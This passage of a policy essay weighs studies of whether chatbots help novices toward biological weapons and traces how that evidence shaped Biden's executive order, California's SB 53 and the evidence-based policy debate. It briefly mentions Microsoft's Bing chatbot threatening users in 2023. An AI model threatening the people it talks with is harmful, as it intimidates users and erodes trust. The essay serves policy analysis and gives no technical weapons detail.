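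Newer models score well on tests of biological knowledge, according to assessments cited by Hong and colleagues, including 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hong and colleagues suggest that such scores may overstate how much a model helps someone doing laboratory work. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested the 2026 models. Legislators this autumn therefore had a controlled test of models more than a year old and the developers' own assessments of newer ones.

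In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. The laboratory trial gives them some support, since more than half the novices without AI grew cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard because of the tacit knowledge involved. But hardly anyone, with or without AI, completed the whole sequence of tasks.

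### What reached the law

Biden's October 2023 executive order defined the models it covered partly by whether they could make it much easier for non-experts to produce or use biological weapons. It imposed reporting duties on developers and made federal funding for life-science research conditional on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders.

Soice and colleagues had recommended three measures: outside evaluation of new models before release, removing dangerous publications from training data, and screening all DNA orders. Only the last had a close counterpart in the order. But Soice and colleagues note that the case for screening had been well known since 2006, so their influence on the order has not been shown. RAND is a more likely source, because it helped with that part of the order and its president had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023, as Amodei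 pointed out.

The order handled the uncertainty fairly well. Its definition did not assume that any model was already dangerous, and a duty to report tests was a reasonable response to a forecast that officials could not check. However, its lower compute threshold had little to do with the claims of 2023, because it covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, whereas Soice's students and Harris's engineers had used chatbots. RAND's and OpenAI's results came too late to affect the order, which Trump rescinded five months before the laboratory trial began.

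California's SB 53 followed in 2025. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Legislators saw thin evidence for this part of the bill that September. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote one paragraph on biological weapons and cited only the MIT exercise, although RAND's and OpenAI's studies had been public for more than a year and a half.

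The staff were somewhat cautious. They called the study a classroom exercise, wrote that chatbots could help attackers "at least in theory", and elsewhere quoted the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report. But they did not mention that the exercise had no comparison group or that the models were two years old. They also distorted the result by writing that the chatbots had "generated" detailed protocols and explained how to disperse the pathogens. Soice and colleagues reported that the chatbots gave links to protocols other scientists had published, and their paper describes no advice on dispersal.

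The amended bill also exempted information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This resembles Zuckerberg's argument about YouTube, although the staff attribute such exemptions only to opposition concerns in general. The exemption rightly compares AI with what people could do without it, but it covers information, while the laboratory trial measured success. A chatbot might help a novice succeed by explaining public instructions and correcting mistakes, without revealing any new fact. It is unclear how a court would treat such help.

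In 2026, federal officials and legislators cited biological weapons less, and hacking more, as a reason to act. Trump's June order singles out models for their hacking ability, and sponsors of the year's bills mostly cited the Hugging Face break-in, although Ted Cruz's negotiations also concerned biological threats. No public statement connects the trial published in February to any of these texts. Mythos and the break-ins explain the shift better than the weak results from the biology studies, because officials had recent examples of AI systems attacking computers and none of AI helping to make a biological weapon.

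### How much evidence should a law need?

Both sides of the wider argument over how much evidence AI regulation needs can use this history. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argues that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until people understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the danger it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress similarly objected to SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

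The biology studies give this side a strong case. The MIT exercise looked alarming partly because it had no comparison group, and when researchers added one, the apparent effect of AI shrank or disappeared. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI in the trial would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual share. A strict rule based on such predictions could do lasting harm for little benefit. For example, Soice and colleagues acknowledged that removing virology papers from training data would make models less useful to virologists.

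On the opposing side, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding proof before acting can prevent the proof from ever appearing, because developers control the models and decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Companies also have a legal reason not to write down the dangers they notice, since opponents could use the documents in court. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986 made it easier to dismiss safety warnings.

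Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of rules. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. "Process" rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues see weak evidence as a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures and say the burden would be light, since leading developers have already promised some of the most demanding ones.

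The pace of the biology research supports acting before laboratory proof is available. The laboratory trial's results came out two and a half years after Amodei's testimony and six months after the trial's last session, and by then developers had newer models. A legislature that insisted on laboratory proof about current models would probably never act.

Some of their other arguments are weaker. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, but similar rhetoric does not show that the danger is similar. They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose, including Li, who later helped lead California's working group. Readers should have known this. But people who warn about the risks can have industry ties too. The chief executive of an AI company gave the best-known warning about biological weapons,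 and the laboratory trial received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, testing and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in these. The main remaining dispute is whether governments should require disclosure before they know how large the danger is. Opponents fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

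On biological weapons, Casper and colleagues have the better argument about testing and reporting, but the results so far give little support for banning models or filtering their training data. California ended up near this position with SB 53, which requires disclosure instead of imposing the release ban in the vetoed SB 1047. But SB 53 sets no standard for the risk assessments developers must describe. A developer could comply by publishing scores on a knowledge test, without comparing how people perform with and without its model.
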